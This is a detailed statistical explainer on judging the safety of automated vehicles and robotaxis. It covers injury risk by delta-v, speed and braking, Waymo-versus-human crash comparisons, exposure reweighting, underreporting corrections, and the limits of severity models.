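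Because the federal file records only the worst injury in a crash, the number of people involved also affects the recorded severity. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* treats injuries in the two cars as independent once delta-v is known, and combines them by adding the two probabilities and subtracting their product. With one person in each car, the chance that at least one has a moderate or worse injury is about 4% in the red-light case and 37% in the case of a car stopped on the freeway. If the robotaxi is empty, only the other driver can be hurt.

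Wang's curves are rough estimates, despite their decimals. The investigators sampled only crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, and recorded injuries only for people in vehicles up to 10 years old. Many records lacked an injury grade or a delta-v, so the rear-end curve is based on about 41% of the occupants in the sample's rear-end crashes. The formula for any injury also gives a 14% chance at a delta-v of zero, perhaps partly because the sampled crashes were fairly serious. The risks at low delta-v are therefore probably too high for the light contacts that make up much of the robotaxi record.

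Wang warns against using the rear-end curve above 40 mph, where there were few cases. The tractor-trailer example is far above that limit. Software estimated delta-v from the damage to the vehicles, and its estimates are less reliable for sideswipes.

Injury risk also depends on the direction of impact. At a delta-v of 32.5 mph, Wang's curve for frontal crashes gives a 42% chance of a moderate or worse injury, twice the figure for rear-end crashes. The frontal group includes head-on crashes and cars that left the road. The rear-end curve covers people in both the car in front and the car behind, so it does not give a separate risk for passengers in a robotaxi hit from behind.

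### Traffic speed and fatal crashes

Delta-v predicts injury once a crash has happened. A separate line of research asks how the number of crashes changes when traffic on a road speeds up or slows down. Göran Nilsson, a Swedish road-safety researcher, proposed what became known as the power model:

fatal crashes after / fatal crashes before = (average speed after / average speed before)⁴

In Nilsson's model, the number of crashes is more sensitive to average speed for more severe crashes. The exponent is 4 for fatal crashes, 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, and 2 for all injury crashes. If the average speed on a freeway falls by 10%, from 70 to 63 mph, the model predicts 34% fewer fatal crashes (0.9⁴ = 0.66) and 19% fewer injury crashes (0.9² = 0.81).

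Rune Elvik, at Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, later pooled the evidence from many speed changes and found that the exponent varied by road type. For fatal crashes, Elvik's 2009 estimates were about 4.1 on rural roads and freeways and 2.6 on urban and residential roads, with wide uncertainty around the urban figure. With these exponents, the same 10% cut in speed would prevent 35% of fatal crashes on a freeway but 24% on a city street. In 2013 Elvik proposed replacing the power curve with an exponential one, in which each additional mile per hour raises the number of crashes by the same percentage. On the exponential curve, a 10% change in speed has a larger effect at 70 mph than at 30 mph because it is a larger change in miles per hour.

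Neither version of the power model can be used to compare a street with a freeway, because both describe a change of speed on a road that otherwise stays the same. Raising the speed from 25 to 65 mph in Nilsson's formula gives 46 times as many fatal crashes, but Scanlon and colleagues found that human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. Freeways have no crossing traffic and far fewer pedestrians, which outweighs the effect of their higher speed on the number of fatal crashes.

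The model concerns the average speed of all traffic, so it also does not apply to one robotaxi that keeps to the limit while everyone else exceeds it. If a robotaxi does 65 mph and the cars behind it do 75, the closing speed is only 10 mph.

### Braking distance and sensing range

Higher speed also leaves less time to avoid a crash. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. Going from 25 to 65 mph multiplies speed by 2.6 and braking distance by 6.8.

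The distances below are based on hard braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity on a dry road and half that on a wet one, with a half-second delay between an object coming into view and the brakes taking hold. Real values vary with tires, load, slope and software.

| | 25 mph | 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the half-second delay | 18 ft | 48 ft |
| Braking distance, dry road | 30 ft | 202 ft |
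| **Total, dry road** | **48 ft** | **249 ft** |
| Braking distance, wet road | 60 ft | 403 ft |
| **Total, wet road** | **78 ft** | **451 ft** |

To stop in time, an automated car has to recognize a stopped car from about 50 feet away on a dry city street and about 250 feet away on a dry freeway. At 250 feet, the stopped car takes up a much smaller part of a camera image and returns fewer laser points. The software must also work out that the object is in its own lane and is not moving. A faster reaction saves more distance at high speed. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 95 feet farther than the automated car before braking at 65 mph, but only 37 feet farther at 25 mph.

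Braking too late to avoid a crash still reduces the risk of injury because it lowers delta-v. Suppose a car at 65 mph detects a stopped car of equal weight only 150 feet ahead on a dry road. It travels 48 feet before braking, brakes over the remaining 102 feet, and hits the stopped car at about 46 mph. Delta-v is then 23 mph, compared with 32.5 mph without braking, and each occupant's chance of a moderate or worse injury falls from 20% to about 6%. At 25 mph, the car would stop from the same distance with 100 feet to spare.

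Steering can avoid a crash when there is no room to stop. ABC7's *Waymo driverless car avoids crash on 10 Freeway in LA, video shows* (2026) describes a video that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, posted in May 2026. In it, a car hits a wall on Interstate 10 and comes to rest in the path of a driverless Waymo, which steers around it. Companies choose which videos to publish, so one success does not show how often the maneuver works. But steering is often better than stopping, because a car that stops in a freeway lane may become the stationary car in the third case.

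### Speed and severity in the IIHS study

The calculations so far predict that crashes at higher speeds are more severe. Teoh and colleagues sorted 736 Level 4 crashes by whether a reasonable person would have called the police, which allows a partial check of this prediction.

The three researchers imagined each vehicle without its expensive sensors and company name, and coded the report "yes", "maybe" or "no". A code stood if two of them agreed, and they discussed the rest. An airbag deployment always counted as "yes", while a person who complained of pain but left the scene generally did not. As a check, they looked at whether the federal file mentioned police involvement. It did so for 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes. The judgement is subjective, but it tracks something real. "Maybe" and "yes" count together below:

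| | Crashes | Share worth a police call |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed limit** | | |
| 25 mph or less | 504 | 18% |
| 30–40 mph | 177 | 29% |
| 45 mph | 35 | 29% |
| Above 45 mph | 16 | 44% |
| **Automated vehicle's pre-crash speed** | | |
| Stopped | 429 | 14% |
| 1–10 mph | 184 | 24% |
| 11–24 mph | 82 | 43% |
| 25–44 mph | 28 | 43% |
| 45 mph or more | 11 | 55% |

Both shares rise with speed, but the fastest groups are small. The 44% is 7 of 16 crashes (95% confidence interval about 23% to 67%), and the 55% is 6 of 11 (about 28% to 79%). It is reasonable to conclude that these crashes are serious more often than crashes of stopped vehicles, but how much more often is unknown.

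Most of the increase also happens at low speed. The share triples between stopped vehicles and those moving at 11 to 24 mph, and is the same at 25 to 44 mph. Part of the increase may come from the type of crash rather than speed. Another driver backing into a robotaxi usually does little damage, and Teoh and colleagues judged only 7% of backing crashes worth a police call. The share was 72% for T-bone crashes, in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another, and 83% for head-on crashes, though there were only six of those.

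Speed limits and speeds driven also differed in this sample. In at least 38 of the 51 crashes on roads with a limit of 45 mph or more, the automated vehicle was going slower than 45 mph. A statistical model that predicts injury from the speed limit therefore uses a speed that few of the vehicles were near.

### Waymo against human drivers on streets

In their main analysis, Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reported crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

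The size of the difference depended on the type of crash:

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate compared with human rate | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 0.25–0.40 |
| Any nonfatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo hits the car ahead (two vehicles) | 2 | 91% lower | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another car hits the Waymo from behind (two vehicles) | 13 | 40% lower | 0.35–1.03 |
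| T-bone or angle | 23 | 61% lower | 0.26–0.59 |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 85% lower | 0.06–0.40 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 19% higher | 0.38–3.69 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the data cannot show whether Waymos are hit from behind less often than human-driven cars, or whether they hit more cyclists. The result for hitting the car ahead is much clearer, even though it is based on two crashes. It fits the braking calculation, since a computer that keeps its distance and reacts quickly should seldom run into the car in front. The computer has less control over the driver behind, whose speed determines the delta-v in the third case. The injury result partly reflects the fact that 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody aboard.

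The 68% figure applies only to surface streets. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so the researchers excluded crashes and miles on interstates and freeways from the human data. Those roads accounted for 22% of the human drivers' police-reported crashes. IIHS's president, David Harkey, qualified the finding in the same way in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), describing driverless cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

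Even among surface streets, the two groups crashed on different roads:

| Speed limit at the crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph or less | 48% | 8% |
| 30–40 mph | 45% | 31% |
| 45 mph | 6% | 18% |
| Above 45 mph | 0% | 20% |
| Unknown | 0% | 24% |

None of the 64 Waymo crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, probably because the cars rarely drove on those roads, so this is not evidence that they are safe there. If they had driven on the same mix of streets as people and had been 68% safer on each, about 12 of the 64 crashes would have happened above that limit. Teoh and colleagues could not check how much the cars drove on fast roads because neither Waymo's mileage nor the human mileage was available by speed limit.

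The mismatch could bias the 68% in either direction. If faster surface roads have fewer crashes per mile than slow ones, including them makes the human benchmark too low and understates Waymo's advantage. If they have more, it overstates the advantage. The benchmark also covers a wider area, since the San Francisco urban area includes Oakland, where Waymo was not running driverless cars.

Only one of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo going 45 mph or more, and it happened on a road with a limit of 45 mph or less.

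## Exposure: whose miles, on which roads, with whom aboard

If most of a fleet's crashes happen on city streets, the streets may be dangerous, or the fleet may do most of its driving there. Telling which requires knowing the fleet's mileage on each kind of road. Similarly, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) had reports of automated cars crashing during left and right turns, but could not tell which turn was riskier because they did not know how often the cars turned each way.

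### How a worse fleet can look safer

Suppose human drivers in a city have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 2.5 on streets, and drive 30% of their miles on freeways. An automated fleet crashes 10% more often per mile on each type of road, but drives 90% of its miles on freeways.

| | Freeways | Streets | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of miles | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.05 |
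| Fleet share of miles | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Fleet crashes per million miles | 1.1 | 2.75 | 1.27 |

Comparing the two all-roads averages makes the fleet look 38% safer, although a passenger would be at greater risk in it on every road in the city. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because people drive most of their miles on the more dangerous roads and the fleet does not. Comparing a driver-assistance system that people use mostly on freeways with the average for all driving is misleading in the same way.

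The fleet's raw crash count is also misleading because 78% of its crashes would happen on freeways, where it is safest per mile. In 10 million miles, it would have about 10 crashes on freeways and 3 on streets.

The bias reverses for a fleet that stays off freeways, as Waymo's driverless cars did from 2021 to 2024. Comparing such a fleet with an all-roads average can make it look worse even if it is safer.

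A fair comparison weights the human crash rates by the fleet's mix of roads. With 90% of their miles on freeways, human drivers would have 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.15 crashes per million miles. The fleet's rate of 1.27 is 10% higher, which is the true difference. This calculation needs human crash rates for each kind of road and the fleet's mileage on each, and researchers rarely have both.

### Separate benchmarks for freeways and streets

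The human figures in the calculation come from the freeway and street benchmarks that Scanlon and colleagues published in 2025. Most earlier benchmarks either pooled all roads or covered only streets. In 2024, Cummings removed interstates from the national figures but left in other freeways and expressways, where traffic is just as fast.

Even a benchmark for a single road type averages over very different streets, so it may not match the streets where robotaxis pick up and drop off their customers. A fleet's own crash rate often can't be calculated either, because few operators publish their mileage.

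### Reweighting to the fleet's neighborhoods

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, narrowed the comparison from the county to the neighborhood. All five researchers worked at Waymo. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the county into grid cells of about half a square mile, and assign each passenger vehicle in a police-reported street crash to its cell.
2. Divide the crashed vehicles in each cell by the human traffic there, which gives a local human crash rate.
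3. Average the local rates, weighting each cell by the fleet's mileage in it.

If mₛ is the fleet's mileage in cell s and λₛ is the human crash rate there, the adjusted benchmark is

benchmark = Σ mₛλₛ / Σ mₛ

This is the rate at which people would have crashed if they had driven where the fleet drove. The 1.15 in the invented example comes from the same formula, with two road types instead of cells.

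Chen and colleagues applied it to 21.9 million driverless miles that Waymo had logged by June 2024, using human crashes from 2022. The table shows how much the adjustment multiplied the human crash rate:

| Crash outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police report | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
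| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

Most of the multipliers are above 1 because Waymo's cars concentrated in commercial districts and on the busy routes between them, where people crash more. The 90% intervals for deaths include 1 in all three cities because the counts are so small.

The multiplier also changes as a service grows. Waymo drove its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco mainly in the Sunset, a neighborhood where people crash less than in the rest of the city. The multiplier was below 1 at that stage and rose above 1 as the cars moved into the northeast. In Arizona, Waymo's early minivans operated only in the suburb of Chandler and had a multiplier of 1.01. The Jaguars that replaced them also served downtown Phoenix and had a multiplier of 1.14. A benchmark calculated for one service area therefore goes out of date when the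 area expands.

The choice of benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate there at 1.56 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Three human benchmarks give three different results:

| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's 1.56 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Urban area including Oakland, 2022–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
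| San Francisco County, 2022 (Chen and colleagues) | 5.86 | 73% lower |
| The same county, reweighted to Waymo's routes (Chen and colleagues) | 8.08 | 81% lower |

Geography does not explain the whole gap between 2.40 and 5.86. Teoh and colleagues included all vehicle types and took their mileage from a different source. That mileage jumped in 2024, possibly because of an error in the state's data. But the reweighted benchmark comes closest to matching the streets where the cars drove.

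The cell-by-cell adjustment has weaknesses. The federal traffic data have no road-by-road counts for local streets, so each cell's total includes crashes on those streets but not their traffic. Smaller cells would match the fleet's routes better, but police records often place crashes too imprecisely for that. Chen and colleagues expect large cells to pull the adjusted benchmark toward the unadjusted one, which would understate the risk on Waymo's routes. Waymo benefits from a higher human benchmark, but it publishes its mileage for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

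### Reweighting to the fleet's hours

Robotaxis also drive later than most people do. In San Francisco, 41% of Waymo's driverless miles fell between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% of human miles. Adjusting for time of day alone raised Chen and colleagues' human benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. They could make this adjustment only for San Francisco, using 2016 traffic estimates that did not separate streets from freeways.

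*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, later used hourly traffic volumes from the traffic-data company Inrix to measure human crash rates in finer detail in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in 2023. Between midnight and 4 a.m., crash rates on surface streets were 2 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on the city and the severity of the crash. People drive only 1.5% of their miles in those hours, according to *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), a Waymo post on the research, while the share of driving that Waymo's cars do overnight is about four times as large. Human drivers with the same mix of places, days and hours as Waymo's fleet would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver.

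Many of the people driving at 2 a.m. on a Saturday are drunk or tired, and their crashes raise the human benchmark. Waymo estimates that over 127 million miles its cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than matched human drivers would have been, with 189 of that difference falling between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. That is a fair estimate of what happens when robotaxis replace the drivers now on the road, but it does not show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober taxi driver on the same shift.

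Scanlon and colleagues' freeway study cites an estimate by the Virginia researcher Noah Goodall that sober, rested, attentive and cautious people crash at two thirds of the rate of all drivers. Two thirds of 1.41 to 1.71 is 0.94 to 1.14, so careful people with Waymo's routes and hours would crash roughly as often as the average driver does overall. The unadjusted benchmark is therefore a reasonable stand-in for them. The two-thirds ratio is national, however, and the gap between careful and average drivers is probably wider at night.

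### Crashes that people never report

An estimated 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, as Scanlon and colleagues did. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the corrected human benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction, the benchmark would be 2.56 and the difference 74%.

Older estimates of unreported crashes were lower. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) cites national studies from 2015 in which people never reported 15% of injury crashes, and another 9% were reported to the police but missing from the databases. Correcting for underreporting with those figures would put Waymo's advantage at 80%. Waymo has an advantage in injury crashes even without the correction, which only changes its size.

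The correction for unreported crashes is much less stable when only property is damaged. Waymo quotes NHTSA's estimate of the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which means multiplying the police count by 2.5 or 3.3. Police-reportable damage starts at $300 in Arizona but $1,000 in California and Texas, so a national correction fits neither Phoenix nor Los Angeles exactly. Nobody has a good margin of error for the correction because NHTSA's estimate combines several surveys and insurance sources.

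Researchers can avoid the problem by counting only crashes severe enough that someone almost always reports them, such as those with a serious injury, but those are rare. The filter that Teoh and colleagues used also avoids it, but requires a judgement about each narrative instead of an assumption about human drivers.

### Matching automated crashes with human ones

A method from medical research needs no mileage at all. A case-control study compares patients who have a disease with similar people who do not, and asks what the patients were exposed to more often. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, adapted the design to vehicles. Their cases were 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California. They matched each one with five police-reported human crashes from the same place, or from a similar place within five miles,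 on the same type of road, and controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. Then they estimated which features were more common in the automated crashes:

| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio, automated to human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 |
| Vehicle turning | 1.99 | 1.42–2.78 |
| Vehicle going straight | 0.30 | 0.18–0.50 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 |
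| Rear-end crash | 0.46 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Side-impact crash | 0.17 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Vehicle running off the road | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Fatal | 0.10 | 0.06–0.16 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding read an odds ratio below 1 for a given condition as evidence that automated vehicles are less likely than human-driven ones to crash in that condition. The design does not support that reading, because the human-driven vehicles used as controls had also crashed. A study of crash risk would need to compare crashes with driving that ended safely.

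What the odds ratio measures becomes clearer if each crash count is written as a rate multiplied by miles. Let A and H be the crash rates of automated and human-driven vehicles, and a and h their miles. The subscript 1 means with a condition such as dusk, and 0 means without it. Then

odds ratio = [(A₁/H₁) ÷ (A₀/H₀)] × [(a₁/a₀) ÷ (h₁/h₀)]

The left bracket compares the automated vehicles' relative risk at dusk with their relative risk at other times. If at dusk they crash half as often as human drivers, and at other times a quarter as often, the bracket equals 2, although they are safer in both conditions. The right bracket measures only exposure. If they drive twice as large a share of their miles at dusk as human drivers do, the odds ratio doubles with no change in risk. Matching on place and hour shrinks this bracket for some features, but not for turning, because a robotaxi circling a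 block to collect a passenger probably turns more often per mile than a commuter.

Matching on the hour should also have removed most differences in daylight, so the 5.25 for dawn and dusk is hard to interpret. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that changing light confuses sensors. The season, or a difference in how companies and police officers record twilight, might also contribute. The interval is wide, probably because there were few cases.

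The study is sometimes cited for its sample of 2,100 automated vehicles, but only its descriptive statistics use that sample, which pools 1,099 Level 4 crashes with 1,001 Level 2 crashes. In the pooled data, 11% of the automated crashes happened in rain, compared with 5% of the human ones, the opposite of the matched result. The rain share was nearly 14 points higher for Level 2 than for Level 4, which implies that the Level 4 share was about 4 or 5%, close to the human figure. The higher pooled share came from supervised Level 2 cars on other roads across the country. The 548 matched crashes are all Level 4, though a human test driver was in control in some of them.

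### Comparing the mix of crashes

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, also compared crashes with crashes, but looked only at how the mix of crash types differs. Removing superseded versions, duplicates, parking-lot incidents and cases where the system was off from 3,773 federal ADS filings left 2,450 distinct crashes from 2021 to 2026. The human-driver crashes came from the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS), NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes, whose data ended in 2024, so the comparison covers only the 828 ADS crashes up to that year. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each operator's narrative and assigned one of the CRSS crash types.

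Driverless vehicles were hard to select because companies report the type of operator differently. Waymo enters "None", while Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that stopped driverless service in 2023, entered a remote operator. Of the 456 crashes marked "None", 455 were Waymo's, so an analysis limited to that value covers almost only Waymo. Including remote operators raises the total to 576. Jang ran the comparison with and without remote operators, and under several definitions of a crash serious enough for police to record.

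Two differences appeared in every version:

- **Turns across another vehicle's path**, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones.
- **Single-vehicle crashes** made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share.

These ranges are for the 576 crashes, and the ratios for the 456 were even lower. The single-vehicle result is the more reliable one. Other fields in the federal file identify crashes into poles, trees and similar objects, and the language model labeled all 59 of those as single-vehicle. It also labeled some other crashes as single-vehicle, which made the difference look smaller than it was.

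No field in the federal file identifies a turn across another vehicle's path, so Jang could not check the model's coding directly. Instead, Jang calculated an upper limit for the driverless share by counting every crash with a left turn or U-turn. This limit was below the human share in the basic comparisons, but it was 1.24 to 1.35 times the human share after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which ADS vehicles drive. The finding therefore depends on the model having classified the narratives correctly.

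Both differences are in the share of crashes of each type, not in crash rates. The shares must add up to 100%, so a fall in one pushes up others. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. An automated fleet covering the same distance is also hit from behind 30 times, but has only 20 other crashes. Its rear-end share is 60%, double that of human drivers, although other drivers hit it from behind just as often. A fleet that crashed three times as often as people in every category would have the same mix of crashes as people, so comparing shares would not reveal its higher crash rate.

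Route choice also affects the mix of crashes. A company that keeps its cars away from difficult left turns will have few crashes on those turns, however well or badly the cars turn. That helps reconcile Jang's result with Abdel-Aty and Ding's odds ratio of 1.99 for turning, which covers every kind of turn and includes vehicles with test drivers. Automated vehicles could have an unusually large share of their crashes while turning but a small share while crossing oncoming traffic.

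Mileage data show that Waymo's small share of one-vehicle crashes reflects a low rate of such crashes, but they can't settle the question for other operators. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer one-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. One-vehicle crashes made up 6% of Waymo's total and 13% of the human total, a ratio of 0.47, which is within Jang's range.

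### Struck cars as a measure of traffic

Rear-end crashes contain some information about exposure. Traffic researchers use a method called quasi-induced exposure, which assumes that the car hit from behind did nothing to cause the crash. If so, careless drivers will hit a fleet's cars from behind more often the more miles the fleet drives, and the number of these crashes can stand in for its mileage. The test statistic is the number of times the fleet's cars hit another vehicle from behind, divided by the number of times another vehicle hit them from behind.

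For human drivers as a group, the ratio of striking to struck cars in two-car rear-end crashes is 1, because each crash has one of each. Jang found a ratio of 0.121 for driverless vehicles in the more serious rear-end crashes (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), so other vehicles hit them about eight times for each time they hit another vehicle. Without Waymo, the dominant operator, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval was wider, from 0 to 0.45.

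Converting this ratio to a rate takes one more number. If other drivers hit the fleet's cars k times as often per mile as they hit human-driven cars, then

fleet's striking rate ÷ human striking rate = 0.121 × k

The method assumes that k is 1, but some evidence suggests it is higher and some suggests it is lower. Teoh and colleagues' figures for Waymo give a k of 0.60, with an interval that extends just above 1. With k at 0.60, the fleet's striking rate would be 93% lower than the human rate, close to the 91% they estimated directly.

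Goodall's earlier data imply a much larger k. In California between 2014 and early 2020, other drivers hit automated test vehicles from behind 17.2 times per million miles. The human rate was 3.6, measured by recording equipment in volunteers' cars. That makes k about 4.8 and the striking rate only 42% lower. But exposure differed, because the volunteers drove everywhere and the test vehicles drove mostly in cities. In business and industrial districts the volunteers' rate was 7.6, which cuts k to 2.3 and makes the striking rate 73% lower. The test location mattered even more: Cruise's cars in downtown San Francisco had a rate of 43.6 and Waymo's in Mountain View 10.4. For today's fleets, k is probably nearer to the IIHS estimate, which covers driverless operation and comparable severity.

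A fleet can raise k by its own behavior, most obviously by braking without warning. Jang checked for this and found that 52% of driverless vehicles in rear-end crashes had stopped before the impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. Jang concluded that the data do not show the bias. The check is weak because a car that brakes hard is often still moving when the driver behind hits it, so abrupt braking could lower the stopped share. Goodall found that drivers hit test vehicles more often when the vehicles were stopped than when they were moving, and thought that where and when the vehicles stopped at intersections was a likelier cause than sudden deceleration.

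Abdel-Aty and Ding's descriptive counts allow a comparison between software and test drivers in the same fleets. Their data include 252 crashes in which a human-driven car rear-ended a Level 4 vehicle and 67 in which the Level 4 vehicle rear-ended another. The ratio of the second kind to the first was about 0.12 when the software was driving the Level 4 vehicle and 0.53 when the test driver was. Some of those test drivers had probably just taken over from the software. Goodall found that in 31 of 88 California crashes recorded as manual, the car had been driving itself until shortly before. Counting such crashes as the software's could raise its ratio.

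The labels for striking and struck cars also need care, because operators write the narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas showed that the ADS vehicle was the striking car, but the language model labeled it that way in only 7. Jang therefore based the 0.121 on the contact areas rather than the text.

### Tow trucks and empty cars

Towing is a distorted measure of severity for robotaxi crashes, because operators often send a truck for a car that a human owner would have driven home. A knock to a sensor may stop the car from driving itself, and company policy may forbid it to continue. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the ADS vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the ADS vehicle is usually stationary and hit by the other vehicle.

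The choice of tow criterion can create or reverse a finding. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, backing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share. When only tows of the other vehicle counted, no backing crashes qualified, and the sideswipe share fell to 0.34 times the human one. Because any tow puts an ADS crash in the federal order's five-day category, that category also includes crashes where the tow mainly reflected the fleet's logistics rather than the severity of the crash.

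The other fact is that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside. In Jang's data 52% of the driverless vehicles that crashed were empty. Among crashes above the severity threshold, the share with an injury was:

| Vehicle | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|
| Driverless, empty | 14% |
| Driverless, occupied | 44% |
| All driverless | 28% |
| Human-driven | 66% |

The apparent gap in severity between human-driven and driverless vehicles is 37.5 percentage points, but it shrinks to 21.8 among occupied vehicles, so empty cars account for about 42% of it. Excluding empty cars is an imperfect adjustment, because an occupied robotaxi is usually on a paid trip, which may differ from a repositioning trip in route, time of day and speed.

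Injury-crash rates should also be read with caution, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate was 81% below the human rate, but about half of the Waymo cars in the counted crashes were empty. If crashes with empty cars had injured someone as often as crashes with occupied ones, Waymo's rate would have been roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as high, which is still about 70% below the human rate. Waymo points out that its injury counts include people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. In its data, the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes, which suggests that empty seats explain only part of the reduction in injuries.

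Excluding empty cars is right for estimating a passenger's risk. But a city benefits when the car that crashes is empty and no one is hurt. Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could cancel this benefit by adding traffic. With an injury-crash rate 82% below that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased, ignoring any effect on other traffic.

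Differences in occupancy can also be mistaken for an effect of road type. If a fleet repositions its empty cars on streets and uses freeways mainly for paid trips, a larger share of its freeway crashes will injure someone, even when the force of impact is the same. An analyst can check for this in the federal file, which has no field for the number of people aboard but has a seat-belt field with a value for a vehicle with no passengers. Jang could use that field to determine, for 99.8% of crashes, whether the car was empty.

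## Severity models: does a highway predict a worse injury?

Few operators publish their mileage, so many researchers work from crash reports alone. They fit severity models, which use features such as road type, speed limit and vehicle movement to predict how badly a crash injured people. Some of these models link highways to worse injuries in automated-vehicle crashes, but the evidence is weak. The best-known result depends on two fatal crashes of Teslas using driver assistance. Later models were fitted to data with almost no highway crashes, or failed to identify the severe crashes.

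### From crash reports to odds ratios

A severity model starts from a table with one row per crash. Some columns hold features, such as road type and weather, and another holds the outcome, such as injury or no injury. The most common method, logistic regression, relates the features to the probability p of injury:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the crash has that feature and 0 if not, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of injury. Software finds the values of b that best fit the recorded outcomes. The odds ratio for the first feature is e raised to the power b₁, the factor that multiplies the odds of injury when that feature is present and the other features stay the same.

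Suppose a file of 200 crashes looks like this:

| | Injury | No injury | Odds of injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Street | 30 | 160 | 0.19 |

The odds ratio for highways is 0.43 / 0.19, or about 2.3. The corresponding probabilities of injury are 30% and 16%, so injury is about 1.9 times as likely, not 2.3 times.

The standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/3 + 1/7 + 1/30 + 1/160) = 0.72, which gives a 95% interval of 0.56 to 9.3 for the odds ratio. On these data, highways might nearly halve the odds of injury or multiply them by nine. About two thirds of the variance comes from the term for the three highway injuries (1/3), so hundreds of extra street crashes would barely narrow the interval.

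Other researchers use decision trees, which split the crashes by whichever feature best separates the outcomes, then split each group again. Many machine-learning methods combine hundreds of trees, which makes the result hard to read, so researchers summarize it with importance scores. A feature's score measures how much the model's predictions depend on that feature. A high score does not mean the feature caused the injuries, and the score usually comes without a margin of error.

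Every row in the table is a crash, so all these methods estimate the chance of injury once a crash has happened and leave out crashes that a vehicle avoided. If a software update prevents minor crashes, the odds of injury rise, as does the severity share, although the update harms nobody.

### The 2019 highway finding

Wang and Li (2019), in *Exploring the mechanism of crashes with automated vehicles using statistical modeling approaches*, concluded that severe injuries are likely on highways because of high travel speeds. They studied 113 crashes, 107 from California collision reports and six from news coverage that they checked against federal investigations.

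Only five of the 113 crashes happened on highways, and 16 injured anyone:

| Worst injury | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Fatal | 3 |
| Incapacitating | 1 |
| Non-incapacitating | 10 |
| Possible | 2 |
| None | 97 |

The four worst crashes all came from news reports. Two were the fatal Tesla crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. In the third, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the fourth, a car ran into the back of a fire truck in Utah, causing an incapacitating injury. Wang and Li classed the Arizona and Utah crashes as local-road.

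Two of the five highway crashes were fatal, compared with one of the other 108. If road type made no difference, the chance of at least two of the three deaths happening on highways would be only about 0.5%. That calculation assumes that all the crashes entered the file in the same way, but the California reports covered every collision, however slight, while news outlets mostly cover crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Without the two Teslas, three highway crashes remain, and none of them killed or incapacitated anyone.

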